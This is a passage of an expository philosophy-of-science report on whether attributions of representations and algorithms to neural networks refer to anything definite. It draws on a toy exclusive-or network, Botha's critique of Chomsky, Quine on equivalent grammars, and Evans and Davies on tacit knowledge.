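# Whether claims about what a neural network represents and computes refer to anything definite

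## Neural networks and the claims made about their insides

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another using many simple units, whose settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Language models and image classifiers are examples. Researchers who look inside these networks describe what they find in terms from psychology and computer science, saying for instance that one network represents the position on a game board or that another adds numbers by a certain algorithm. In this report, any claim of this sort is an attribution, and the referent of a term in it is whatever that term picks out in the world. Some attributions may not have referents that anyone could identify, and more than one description of a network's insides may be right. In 1979, the linguist Rudolf Botha raised a similar worry about Noam Chomsky's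 theory of mental representations.

### A network small enough to read

A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers.

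Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, go through an example with just two hidden units, which they take from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. There are two inputs, each 0 ("off") or 1 ("on"), and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is on. Logicians call this function exclusive or. With $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the activations of the hidden units, the whole network is

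$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1),\qquad \text{output}=h_1-2h_2.$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Nine numbers fix it completely: six weights and three biases, two of which are zero.

A person chose those nine numbers, but larger networks get their weights through training. The weights start out random. The network runs on an example, a formula measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and every weight then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network produces the wanted outputs. Nobody specifies what the hidden units should do. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A large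 language model has billions of weights and is trained to predict the next word or piece of a word.

### What the claims say

The simplest claim about what a network represents is that it has some feature. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives the example of a curve detector, something inside an image-recognition network that responds when the picture contains a curve. Single units often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers usually take features to be directions in the space of activations, or fixed mixtures of units, rather than single units. In the small network, the hidden activations are two numbers, which give a point on a plane, and the mixture $h_1-h_2$ is one direction on that plane. Its value is 1 whenever at least one input is on and 0 otherwise, so someone could claim that the network has an "at least one" feature.

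To say that a state *represents* something is also to say what the state is about. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers examining the neurons (units) of text-processing networks in the mid-2010s found some that tracked line length and others that tracked brackets or quotation marks. Philosophers call the internal state the vehicle and what it represents the content. In the small network, $h_1$ is a vehicle, and the natural candidate for its content is the number of inputs that are on. But the values 0, 1 and 2 also fit "at least one input is on, and more strongly so if both are".

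A claim that a network computes a certain function describes which outputs the whole network gives for which inputs. The small network, for example, computes exclusive or. A claim that it uses a particular algorithm also describes the steps it takes to get from input to output. *Mind, computational theories of* (Block and Rey 1998) describes algorithms as simple step-by-step procedures that a machine could carry out. One might say that the small network counts the inputs that are on, then subtracts two if both are. This is true only if the network passes through states that correspond to the count and the subtraction.

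### One function, several procedures

Two machines can compute the same function using different algorithms. To multiply 6 by 7, one machine adds sixes until it has added seven of them. Another looks up the answer in a table of the hundred products of single digits. Both output 42, and they agree on every pair of single digits, so they compute the same function over that range. But the adding machine computes 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 along the way, while the lookup machine computes none of these as a step, even though its table contains them. The adding machine can also multiply 12 by 7, which the lookup machine can't do because its table has no row for 12.

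Networks can differ in the same way. A second network also has two hidden units, but one computes $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$, the other computes $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$, and the output is their sum. It gives the same output as the first for every row of the table, but no part of it counts. Each hidden unit responds to one of the two ways the inputs can differ. Given 0.5 and 0.5, the counting network returns 1 and this one returns 0, but exclusive or is not defined for halves, so this does not show that either network computes it wrongly. Barez and colleagues make the same point about large models, where the difference matters more. Of two models with identical behavior, one may rely on features that generalize and the other on a shortcut that fails in new conditions.

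In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed a way of sorting such descriptions that people who study networks still use. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) quotes his example of a cash register. The computational level describes what the device does and why. A cash register adds, so the relevant theory is arithmetic. The algorithmic level describes the symbols and the procedure, perhaps Arabic numerals added from the right-hand column, with a carry whenever a sum exceeds 9. The implementation level describes the hardware, where a digit might be a position on a ten-notch metal wheel or an electrical state in a circuit. Marr remarked that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives more modern examples of implementations: Python code on a laptop, C++ on a PC, and a person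 sorting index cards by hand.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, show how much analysis at the computational level can reveal about a model without examining its internals. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is common in text, even on tasks where that ought to make no difference. They report that GPT-4, by now an old model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. They presume that this is because 30 appears more often in writing. This is a success for computational-level analysis, but it doesn't identify the procedure that produces the wrong counts.

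The levels are less clearly separated in practice than in the cash register example. Ku and colleagues place the study of circuits (parts of a network that produce some behavior) at the implementation level, whereas Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define the field that studies circuits as the translation of a network's inner computations into human-understandable *algorithms*. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that add the way a clock adds hours. It says that much of the confusion over whether these networks share a solution comes from comparisons that mix levels. But it places its own finding at the computational level and, in the same sentence, calls it an algorithm.

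Decades ago, McClamrock argued that the number of levels of algorithm in a system is an empirical matter, and that there may well be several, as when one program runs on top of another. He thought Marr's three levels were better understood as three kinds of question that one can ask about any of these levels. He recalls a 1985 dispute in which Donald Broadbent, a defender of traditional psychological models, held that those models were the algorithmic ones and that networks merely implemented them. McClelland and Rumelhart, who built networks, replied that theirs was the algorithmic level. McClamrock thought the dispute was pointless. Two descriptions are rivals only if they give incompatible answers to the same question, so "it adds" and "it adds by carrying" are both true of the cash register.

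### Missing evidence and missing facts

Suppose that two attributions do conflict and the evidence fits both. That can happen for two very different reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She cannot have bought six oranges, but she could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Although the evidence underdetermines what she bought, there is still an answer, and we could find it by looking in her bag.

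Now suppose that the bag holds two oranges and six apples, and that she paid with a single ten-dollar bill. Neither the receipt nor a film of the transaction would show which part of the bill paid for the oranges. The sums would come out right under a rule that the left-hand four-tenths paid for them, but also under a rule that the right-hand four-tenths did. This is indeterminacy, which means that no fact, known or unknown, makes one of the competing descriptions correct.

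The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes transient underdetermination, which lasts only until better evidence comes in, from permanent underdetermination, which no possible evidence would remove. Even permanent underdetermination does not amount to indeterminacy. If a bag of oranges burned before anyone looked inside, along with every trace of the purchase, it would still have held a definite number of oranges.

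The best-known claim of real indeterminacy is about language. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that a sentence always has alternative translations and that, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, "nothing objective in the world can decide which translation is the right one". *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* explains that, on his view, more evidence would not help because there is no well-defined meaning for it to uncover. Many philosophers reject this thesis.

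The two exclusive-or networks are a clear case of underdetermination. Someone who sees only the four outputs cannot tell which network produced them, but can find out by looking inside the network. It is much less clear what one would have to examine to learn whether $h_1$ represents a count.

### Opening the box

Interpretability research is the attempt to find out what networks have learned and why they behave as they do. The branch called mechanistic interpretability does this by studying internal states and computations, and Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it also makes causal claims and tests them by changing something inside. A few tools do most of the work:

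- A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary.
- A circuit is a part of a network that, on the researchers' account, produces a given behavior.
- An intervention changes an internal state so that researchers can observe the effect on the output.

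A probe would easily find the "at least one" feature in the small network, since $h_1-h_2$ gives it exactly. But a plain probe shows only that the information can be read from the network, not whether the network uses it. Interventions give better evidence of use. When both inputs are on, forcing $h_2$ to zero changes the output from 0 to 2, so the output depends on $h_2$. A more demanding method, causal abstraction, checks whether interventions on a network match interventions on a simpler algorithm.

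Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from language models, according to a survey by Barez and colleagues. But most methods for finding circuits still explain only how a model arrives at one particular token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers have no widely accepted standard for judging whether an explanation is right. The survey also lists as an open problem whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description or accept several valid ones.

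This question also arises for brains, but it is more pressing for neural networks. A neuroscientist who cannot say which of two descriptions of a brain is correct can fairly reply that nobody has measured enough of it. People who have a network's files cannot give that reply, because they can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and run the program again. Ku and colleagues point out that the weights of many leading systems are not available outside the companies that made them, so outsiders can still fairly say that they lack the measurements.

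A complete account of what the parts did is always available. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it the straightforward explanation. It is a trace of the whole computation on a given input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the resulting output. For the small network with both inputs on, the trace is 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 − 1 = 1, then 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. According to the paper, such traces are typically poor explanations because they are neither concise nor illuminating. Nobody could understand the full trace of a model with billions of weights, and some disputes about large models probably arise only for that reason. Those disputes are cases of underdetermination that more work may resolve.

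Three lines of arithmetic are easy to take in, and there is still room to disagree about them. One researcher says that the network counts the inputs that are on and takes away two if both are. Another says that it works out whether at least one input is on, works out whether both are, and subtracts. Each description gives the right output in all four cases, and on paper they differ only in where the brackets go:

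$$h_1-2h_2=(h_1-h_2)-h_2.$$

The first researcher can point out that the network has a unit for the count and no unit for "at least one". The second can answer that features are usually directions rather than single units, and that $h_1-h_2$ is as good a direction as any. The intervention on $h_2$ does not cleanly settle the dispute either. Forcing $h_2$ to zero also changes $h_1-h_2$ from 1 to 2, so the second researcher can object that it changed two quantities in their description at once.

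## Botha's test of Chomsky's mental entities

The claims Botha attacked come from Chomsky's 1976 article "On the biological basis of language capacities". English speakers can turn the sentence "Violins are easy to play sonatas on" into the question "What violins are easy to play sonatas on?" but not "What sonatas are violins easy to play on?" Chomsky wanted to explain why speakers reject the second question although no teacher ever warned them against it.

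English forms questions by moving a phrase such as "who", "what" or "what sonatas" to the front, an operation that linguists call wh-movement. A clause that already begins with such a word is an "island": in general, no other phrase of this kind can move out of it. That is why nobody says "What do you wonder who bought?" On Chomsky's analysis, "to play sonatas on" is an island too, although it doesn't sound like one. At one stage in the building of the question, it has the form

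[which for PRO to play sonatas on *t*]

Speakers don't pronounce "which" or "for" here. PRO stands for the missing subject, and *t*, the "trace", marks where "which" came from. To ask about the sonatas, a speaker would have to move "what sonatas" out of a clause that already begins with "which".

So far this is a theory about English sentences. Chomsky then went further, in a passage that Botha (1979) quotes in *Methodological Bases of a Progressive Mentalism*. He proposed that a mental representation containing the bracketed clause exists, and that so does the mental computation that derives the question and breaks the island rule along the way. (By a representation he meant a structure in the mind, which did not have to be about anything.) "In short, we propose (tentatively, hesitantly, etc.) that our theory is true," he wrote. He asked whether this went beyond what was legitimate, and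 answered that it didn't.

### The astronomer and the sun

To defend this step, Chomsky compared the linguist to an astronomer who sees only light from the sun's outer layers and infers from it that nuclear reactions occur deep inside. If asked how he knows that the reactions are physically real, the astronomer can repeat his evidence and explanation, or he can look for more direct evidence, such as neutrinos, particles that the reactions release and that escape into space. Detecting them would make him more confident in his explanation, but in Chomsky's view there is no separate question about whether the reactions are real.

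Chomsky held the same view about brains. He imagined someone finding a pattern of electrical activity that appears whenever a person speaks or understands a sentence with a wh-clause. He wrote that this would be new and perhaps good evidence for the theory, but that it would bear on "psychological reality" only in the way that speakers' judgments about sentences already do. A probe finds roughly this kind of pattern in a neural network.

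Chomsky also compared mental structures to computer programs, in a passage Botha quotes in *External Evidence in the Validation of Mentalistic Theories* (1979). He wrote that linguists impute existence to mental structures in just the sense in which we impute existence to a program that we believe a computer somehow represents.

Chomsky had modeled his astronomer on a 1976 paper on solar neutrinos by John Bahcall and Raymond Davis. Botha read the paper and found that it did not match the example. Bahcall and Davis's measurements disagreed with a well-established theory, and they wanted to know whether the astronomy or the physics was at fault. Nobody had challenged them to show that the reactions were real. They called their neutrino experiment crucial and never considered just repeating the old evidence. Botha was right about this, but Chomsky could have given up the example and kept his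 view.

Chomsky himself had mentioned a difference that is a more serious problem for his comparison of linguistics with physics. He conceded that physicists posit actual physical entities and processes, while linguists were "keeping to abstract conditions that unknown mechanisms must meet". Botha thought this was a difference of principle, but Chomsky thought it was not, since people knew too little about the brain for linguists to do more.

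### The argument from identification

Botha published his argument in 1979, and a version of it appeared in the journal *Synthese* in 1980. Put in order, it runs:

1. If nobody can uniquely identify the entities that a claim posits, the claim that they exist is ontologically indeterminate.
2. If an existence claim is ontologically indeterminate, nothing could refute it, even in principle.
3. If nothing could refute a claim, even in principle, it is not empirical.
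4. Nobody can uniquely identify Chomsky's mental representations and computations.
5. So the claim that they exist is not empirical.

Botha thought that only the fourth step needed defending. The first three come from falsificationism, the view, due mostly to Karl Popper, that a claim is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false. Chomsky had equated "empirical" with "falsifiable in principle", so Botha thought he was holding Chomsky to Chomsky's own standard.

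Botha's test requires that the entities a theory posits be uniquely identifiable, meaning that a scientist, given any entity, can decide non-arbitrarily whether it is of the kind posited. This allows for many such entities and for more than one correct theory. Physicists can identify protons, for example, because they can tell them from everything else, even though the sun contains a vast number of them.

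Ontological indeterminacy also differs from the indeterminacy that Quine alleged about grammars as well as translations. Quine denied that there was a fact to find, whereas Botha complained that Chomsky had not stated his claims clearly enough for anyone to look for one.

His example of a claim that passes is the basic reaction in the sun:

$$4p \;\to\; \alpha + 2e^{+} + 2\nu$$

Four protons fuse into an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and give off two positrons and two neutrinos. Physicists understand the properties of each particle well enough to recognize it. They can quantify the reaction and, as Bahcall and Davis pointed out, reproduce the process in fusion reactors on Earth.

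Botha's example of a claim that fails his test is that wh-movement exists as part of the mental computation behind the sonata question. Even if a neuroscientist could record everything that happens in a speaker's head, Chomsky's theory gave no way to determine which event was wh-movement, whether it had to occur every time the speaker heard the question, whether it could occur only after another event had built the bracketed clause, or how a trace differed from nothing at all. This was because the theory described wh-movement as an operation on strings of words and never as an event in a mind. Botha concluded that "computation" and "representation", as Chomsky used them, were "at best metaphors, at worst completely contentless".

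Botha's comparison with neuroscience is closer to the case of networks. Chomsky had pointed out that nobody objects when physiologists make claims about innateness, such as the claim that an animal's genes fix the range of line orientations a given neuron in its visual system can come to respond to. Botha replied that neurons exist whatever one's theory of vision. A physiologist can put a microelectrode into the visual system of a kitten or a young rabbit before its eyes open and find out which properties the neurons already have. If someone claims that the island rule is innate, there is nothing to put an electrode into, because nobody knows of such a rule except through a particular theory of grammar.

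### What Botha did not demand

Botha counted an entity as identifiable even if scientists can pick it out only by its effects. Nobody observes atoms directly, he wrote, but physicists identify them by the tracks they leave in a cloud chamber. Physicists can also act on electrons with a magnetic field, and the electrons react.

Botha did not ask for proof that Chomsky's mental entities exist, since no empirical science can prove that anything exists. He also accepted idealizations such as perfect levers and ideal fluids, because physicists can say which properties of real bars and fluids they left out. He objected to idealizations with no identifiable real counterpart. Chomsky called the language faculty an idealized system but, on Botha's reading, never said what the non-ideal version of a trace would be.

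Botha considered two defenses of Chomsky. One is that linguists refute and revise their theories all the time, so the theories must be refutable. Botha agreed, but said that linguists refute the theory of which sentences are grammatical, while his charge concerned the additional claim about the mind.

The other defense is that scientists test a theory as a whole, so it can be empirical even if some of its claims can't be refuted individually. Botha answered that scientists can test a theory only through particular hypotheses in it. This is too quick, because a hypothesis in physics usually yields a prediction only in combination with several others. Botha also argued, more convincingly, that a linguist who exempts some claims from testing has to say why those claims and not others, and that the existence claims he attacked were typical of Chomsky's.

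### The argument from evidence

Botha's other argument does not depend on what mental entities are like. Let A be a grammar of English, and let B be the same grammar plus the claim that its rules and structures exist in speakers' minds. For the added claim to be empirical, some possible evidence must bear on B but not on A. Otherwise, the claim is evidentially indeterminate, and B differs from A only in wording or metaphysics.

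One can accept A and reject B, as in the position that the philosopher Jerrold Katz called Platonism. A Platonist treats grammar as an abstract science like arithmetic, about sentences rather than minds, and tests it against speakers' judgments of which sentences are acceptable. Chomsky used the same judgments, so they can't support his view over the Platonist's. The evidence Botha lists as "external" might. It includes how people process sentences, how brain damage affects their speech, how languages change, and what is known of the brain and the genes. Chomsky welcomed such evidence, but he did not think he needed it, and he denied that it had any privileged status.

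The exclusive-or network from the previous section has the same structure on a small scale. Let A be the claim that the output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and let B be A plus the claim that the network computes this by counting. The four outputs support A but are no evidence of counting, since a network that does not count gives the same outputs. The activations of the hidden units are evidence about whether the network counts.

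Botha distinguished evidential indeterminacy from underdetermination. All empirical claims are underdetermined, because they go beyond the evidence for them, and there is nothing wrong with that. A claim is evidentially indeterminate if no evidence of the right kind could ever bear on it.

By that definition, though, his argument has a gap. Chomsky said only that linguists did not *need* evidence from outside speakers' judgments, not that there could be none, and he expected studies of how people produce, recognize and recall sentences to bear on his rules. Botha tried to close the gap by pointing out that Chomsky's theory was about an ideal speaker who never forgets, gets distracted or makes a slip, which seems to make the memory and slips of real speakers irrelevant to it. But Botha himself proposed theories that would connect the ideal speaker to real ones, and if such theories are possible,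 evidence from real speakers could bear on Chomsky's rules after all. His argument therefore establishes less than he claimed, but it still shows that a linguist who relies on judgments about sentences alone has given no reason to believe B rather than A.

### Conditions for a better theory

Botha did not want linguists to stop talking about the mind. He proposed a "progressive mentalism" and laid down conditions that its claims should meet. These six matter most here:

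- **Reality Condition:** Existence claims must refer in the end, if need be by way of idealizations, to entities that are real and uniquely identifiable.
- **Determinacy Condition:** The content of the claims must be specific enough to test.
- **Physical Basis Condition:** A mental entity does not count as existing unless the mechanisms of the brain somehow realize it.
- **Performance Condition:** A mental entity does not count as existing unless people put it to use in speaking and understanding.
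- **Novelty Condition:** The data that a claim was meant to explain cannot also serve to test it.
- **External Evidence Condition:** The new evidence must come from something other than speakers' judgments about sentences.

Botha based the Physical Basis and Performance Conditions on Chomsky's own remarks and offered them as samples that needed to be made more precise. They rest on the philosopher Dudley Shapere's principle that saying something exists implies that it can interact with other things that exist. The word "somehow" in the Physical Basis Condition needs to be made more precise because a network's weights and activations somehow realize everything the network does. Until someone specifies how, the condition rules out very little for networks.

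Botha used the term "bridge theory" for a theory of how the ideal system in a grammar connects to something outside it, such as the processing of sentences. The better the bridge theory, the more weight evidence from outside the grammar deserves. He found an example in the work of the linguist Joan Bresnan, who wanted an explicit mapping from the rules of a grammar to the operations of a model of language use, with different types of rule mapped to different operations. If a grammar would not fit any such model, she took this as a sign that it might be psychologically unrealistic, and she changed her own grammar so that it would fit more easily. Researchers who test for algorithms in neural networks rely on a similar mapping, the alignment map, which specifies which states of the network stand for which variables of the algorithm.

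Botha contrasted this with a 1977 paper by Chomsky and Howard Lasnik, who proposed "filters", rules that exclude certain strings of words. They noted that the filters seemed to help with a strategy that listeners use to find the main clause. One filter, which excludes "I believe sincerely John", was unlikely to help with any such strategy. Chomsky and Lasnik remarked that it was different from the rest, but they did not count this against it. Botha complained that evidence about listeners could support a filter but apparently never count against one.

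### Chomsky's reply and Slezak's

In *Rules and Representations* (1980), Chomsky restated his position that to call a theory of grammar psychologically real is only to say that it is true, and that we should tentatively take the best theory we have to be true. He compared this with physics, where researchers do not find the best theory of some domain and then ask whether it has a further property called physical reality.

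This is a convincing answer to people who wanted a theory to be shown real as well as true. If it is true that there are electrons in a wire, the electrons exist, and nobody needs to check for their existence separately. But this answer does not address Botha's question. A theory is true if things are as it describes them, and Botha asked which things Chomsky's theory describes. It may be true of English that the sonata question breaks the island rule, whatever goes on in anyone's head. Chomsky meant something more than that, and repeating that the theory is true does not explain what more he meant.

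The philosopher Peter Slezak defended Chomsky in 1981. Botha (1982), in *On How Not to Argue About Chomskyan Mentalism*, quotes him at length, with little sympathy. Slezak argued that Botha had missed the point of Chomsky's astronomer example. He thought Chomsky was mocking the silly question of whether the things in an accepted explanation are *really* there, not drawing a careful parallel with solar physics. Slezak compared the question to a joke about a man seeing a steam locomotive for the first time, who is told about the fire, the steam and the wheels and says he understands everything except where they put the horse.

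Botha replied that Chomsky's astronomer is dissatisfied with his evidence and goes looking for neutrinos, which would make no sense if the question were a joke. Botha seems to read the article's wording more accurately, but Slezak better describes Chomsky's attitude, since Chomsky denied outright that evidence about reality is a separate category. As Botha said, neither of his main arguments needs the analogy. Slezak had not addressed the argument from evidence.

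Slezak's more serious objection was to Botha's statement that Chomsky posited "nonactual mechanisms", which Slezak called a confusion of Botha's own making. Slezak held that Chomsky posited ordinary mechanisms, presumably in the brain, and specified them abstractly, much as a program specifies what a computer does without describing its circuits. Botha admitted that the phrase was unfortunate but answered that his argument works just as well without it, since calling the theory a specification does not help anyone find what "trace" or "wh-movement" refers to.

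Botha did not think that comparing mental structures to computer programs helped either. The philosopher James Moor had pointed out that the line between software and hardware depends on who draws it. For someone who writes in Fortran, the machine-language program underneath counts as hardware. Moor also noted that programs are physical, and that people programmed early computers by plugging in wires. Botha asked whether mental structures also have a physical basis of their own, and if not, what the comparison was supposed to clarify.

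The comparison with software fails because nobody wrote a grammar into a speaker's brain or an algorithm into a trained network. Programmers write a program, and the tools that load it into a machine follow known rules about where each part goes. The shifting line between software and hardware is not a serious problem for the comparison, because engineers can still establish which program a machine has in its memory.

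### What survives of the argument

Slezak was right that an abstract description can still refer to something definite. For example, the claim that Marr's cash register has a state that records a carry doesn't specify the hardware, but it implies when that state arises and that the state adds one to the next column. A technician could search for such a state and determine whether the machine has one. Botha has no grounds to object, since he accepts that physicists identify electrons by what electrons do.

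So the fourth step of Botha's argument holds for Chomsky's claims as they stood in 1976, but not for abstract claims in general. A technician would need to know when the bracketed clause has to be present in a speaker and what would go differently if it were absent, and Chomsky specified neither. Even sympathetic linguists doubted that this was a detail to fill in later. Botha quotes Mary-Louise Kean, a follower of Chomsky's, who assumed that a theory of how people process sentences would contain mechanisms different in kind from the rules of grammar.

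The second step, from indeterminacy to irrefutability, is also weaker than it looks. Gregor Mendel explained the ratios of traits in his pea plants by hereditary factors that nobody in the nineteenth century could have picked out in a cell, but his theory was refutable because it predicted the results of crosses he had not yet made. Botha could reply that the crosses identified the factors by their effects. But then a linguist can say that traces also have effects, on which sentences speakers accept. The only good answer to the linguist is Katz's Platonism, which predicts the same judgments without putting any traces in the mind. Botha described his two arguments as independent, but once he lets people identify things by their effects, the argument from identification depends on the argument from evidence.

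The third step depends on falsificationism. Botha acknowledged in his closing chapter that this philosophy has real defects, and said he had adopted it because Chomsky and his followers had. A reader who rejects it can drop the word "empirical" and lose little. Anyone who claims that something exists in a mind should still be able to say what would count as an instance of it, and should have some evidence that could not be explained equally well by someone who denied its existence.

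### Whether experiments would have helped

Chomsky and Botha also disagreed about what prevented better evidence. Chomsky wrote that if scientists could treat humans as they treat other organisms, they might investigate the mechanisms of language through intrusive experiments and by controlling the conditions in which a child's language grows, but "the barriers to this direct investigation are ethical." Botha thought the more basic barrier was methodological, because experiments can only test definite claims. Without such claims, he wrote, these experiments could make the theory more precise only by accident.

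In 1979 nobody could check which of them was right. Neural networks permit intrusive experiments, so they offer a test.

The exclusive-or network supports Botha. The researchers who disagreed over whether it computes a count, $h_1$, or "at least one", $h_1-h_2$, can set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to any values they like, and they will agree about every result. No such experiment can decide between the two descriptions, because anyone who knows $h_2$ and either quantity can calculate the other. The researchers disagree about whether a quantity needs its own unit before the network can be said to compute it, and complete access to the network does not help them until they settle that.

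But Botha was wrong to think that looking without first having a definite claim helps only by accident. Researchers found the line-length and quotation-mark units that Barez and colleagues describe this way. Once they had seen such a unit, they could make a definite claim about it and test that claim on new text. So Chomsky's hope that direct investigation would narrow the gap was reasonable, provided that researchers eventually turn the findings into testable claims.

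Botha wrote about speakers of English. Applied to an attribution about a network, his test comes down to these questions:

1. Which states, directions or parts of the network would count as the referent, and which would not? Someone who says that the network counts should be able to take any direction in its activations and decide, by a rule fixed in advance, whether it is the count.
2. What does the referent do? The claim should imply what happens to the rest of the network, and to the output, when someone changes it.
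3. What evidence bears on the attribution that does not bear equally on a plain description of which outputs follow which inputs?
4. Does any of that evidence come from outside the data that suggested the attribution in the first place, and could it have gone against it?

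## How two systems with the same behaviour can follow different rules

Botha asked whether anyone could find the entities in Chomsky's theory. Nine years earlier, in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) had asked what would make one grammar the one that speakers use when another allows the same sentences. He imagined two systems of English grammar, an old-fashioned one that draws on Latin and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen, and supposed that they were extensionally equivalent, meaning that they allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. In his example, boys in one Danish school learn English from the Latin-style grammar, boys in another learn it from Jespersen's, and in the end they all sound alike.

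Both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. For Quine, guiding was a matter of cause and effect, and a rule could guide only someone who knew it and could state it. By that standard, neither grammar guides native speakers of English, though both fit their speech. Chomsky and his followers wanted something between fitting and guiding. They held that native speakers implicitly have one grammar in their minds, and not an equivalent one, and that it shapes what they say even though they can't state it.

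Quine accepted that speakers build sentences out of parts, since nobody could learn infinitely many sentences one at a time. But he doubted that speakers unconsciously prefer one way of building sentences over another that produces the same sentences. For example, one grammar might build "Dogs chase cats" by grouping "dogs chase" and then adding "cats", while another groups "chase cats" and then puts "dogs" in front. He argued that asking speakers which grouping is real doesn't help, because the linguists who ask don't know what they mean by the question.

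Quine wrote that if it makes sense to say that one grammar implicitly guides a speaker, this must show in what the speaker is disposed to do in observable circumstances. Accepting some strings of words and rejecting others is not enough, because equivalent grammars allow the same strings. Quine suggested that the relevant dispositions might be to accept certain transformations of a sentence or certain inferences from it. He was open to the idea of implicit guidance but wanted criteria for it first.

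### Chomsky's answer

Chomsky thought that linguists faced only the underdetermination that every science faces. He gave much the same answer to doubts about whether grammars are psychologically real: a grammar should be treated like any other scientific theory, as the philosopher Michael Devitt summarizes it in a chapter of Barber's collection *Epistemology of Language* (2003). Ludlow's *The Philosophy of Generative Linguistics* (2011) makes a similar comparison with chemistry, which explains facts about substances by the properties of more basic things such as atoms.

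The comparison does not answer Quine's complaint. Two chemists who disagree about the structure of a molecule can usually say what would be different if one of them were right. Quine argued that linguists could not say what would be different if "dogs chase" were a real unit, so they did not know what further evidence to look for. This problem is worse than ordinary underdetermination, but Quine made a stronger claim about translation, that there was no fact to find. A good criterion for whether a unit is real would answer his complaint about grammars.

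Devitt raises another objection to Chomsky, similar to Katz's, that a grammar might be true of something other than a mind. A bee that has found food returns to the hive and dances. The angle between its run and the vertical equals the angle between the food and the sun, as seen from the hive. Scientists worked out this rule long ago, but they still don't know how the bee follows it. Devitt calls rules that describe the products of an ability "structure rules" and rules that govern the process of making them "processing rules".

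The rules that a system's outputs obey can be entirely separate from the rules the system applies to produce them. Devitt describes a machine that takes in formulas of logic and derives new ones from them. Everything it puts out obeys the rules for well-formed formulas, but the machine applies only rules of inference. So even a perfect grammar of English might describe English sentences without describing anything that speakers do to produce them.

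### Evans's hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a criterion in 1981. He considered a tiny language with ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry. The predicate "F" means "is bald" and "G" means "is happy", so "Fa" means that John is bald.

One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each stating what one sentence means. Another has ten axioms for the names, such as "'a' refers to John", and ten for the predicates, such as "'F' is true of bald things". Its last axiom is a rule of combination, on which a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of whatever its name refers to. These 21 axioms yield the same meanings for all 100 sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes a debate about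 whether speakers know only the results of such a theory or its axioms as well.

A speaker who already understands all 100 sentences fits both theories. Evans's idea was to look at how such an ability comes and goes.

- **Learning:** Ten sentences ("Fa", "Gb" and so on up to "Oj") contain every word once. A speaker who learns word by word, and can tell names from predicates, could then understand the other 90 on first hearing them. Someone who learns from a list would have to learn those 90 separately.
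- **Loss:** If an injury destroys the first speaker's grasp of "a", all ten sentences containing "a" go together. The list-learner could lose "Fa" and still understand "Ga".
- **Revision:** If the word-by-word speaker comes to think that "F" means "is bearded", the understanding of ten sentences changes at once. The list-learner changes only the entry for the sentence that prompted the correction.

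None of this requires speakers to be able to state the axioms. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that, on this proposal, the axioms describe speakers' dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, rather than the contents of speakers' beliefs. Wright objected to the proposal and offered an alternative, but *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) argues that his alternative presupposes the account that Evans began.

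A single pattern can mislead. Suppose a list-learner stores sentences in memory as if in a filing cabinet, with one drawer for each name. Losing the drawer for "a" would remove exactly the ten sentences that the word-by-word speaker loses. But the cabinet would not help with a sentence not yet stored in it, so we could still tell the two speakers apart by their pattern of learning.

### Davies's mirror constraint

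In 1987 the philosopher Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general requirement, the mirror constraint. Under this constraint, a speaker tacitly knows a theory of meaning only if the causal structure of the speaker's ability to understand sentences mirrors the structure of the theory's derivations. If the theory uses the same axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, one state of the speaker must play a corresponding part in causing the speaker to understand all of them.

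Ruling out the list does little to answer Quine, who had granted that speakers don't learn sentences separately. He wanted to know how to choose between two manageable grammars. Davies therefore considered a closer rival, which has no separate rule of combination and instead includes in each predicate's axiom how the predicate combines with a name. Its axiom for "F" is that a sentence joining "F" to a name is true if and only if whatever the name refers to is bald.

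| Theory | Number of axioms | Sentences that depend on each axiom |
|---|---|---|
| List | 100 | 1 |
| Rule of combination | 21 | 10 for each word, 100 for the rule |
| Combining predicates | 20 | 10 for each word |

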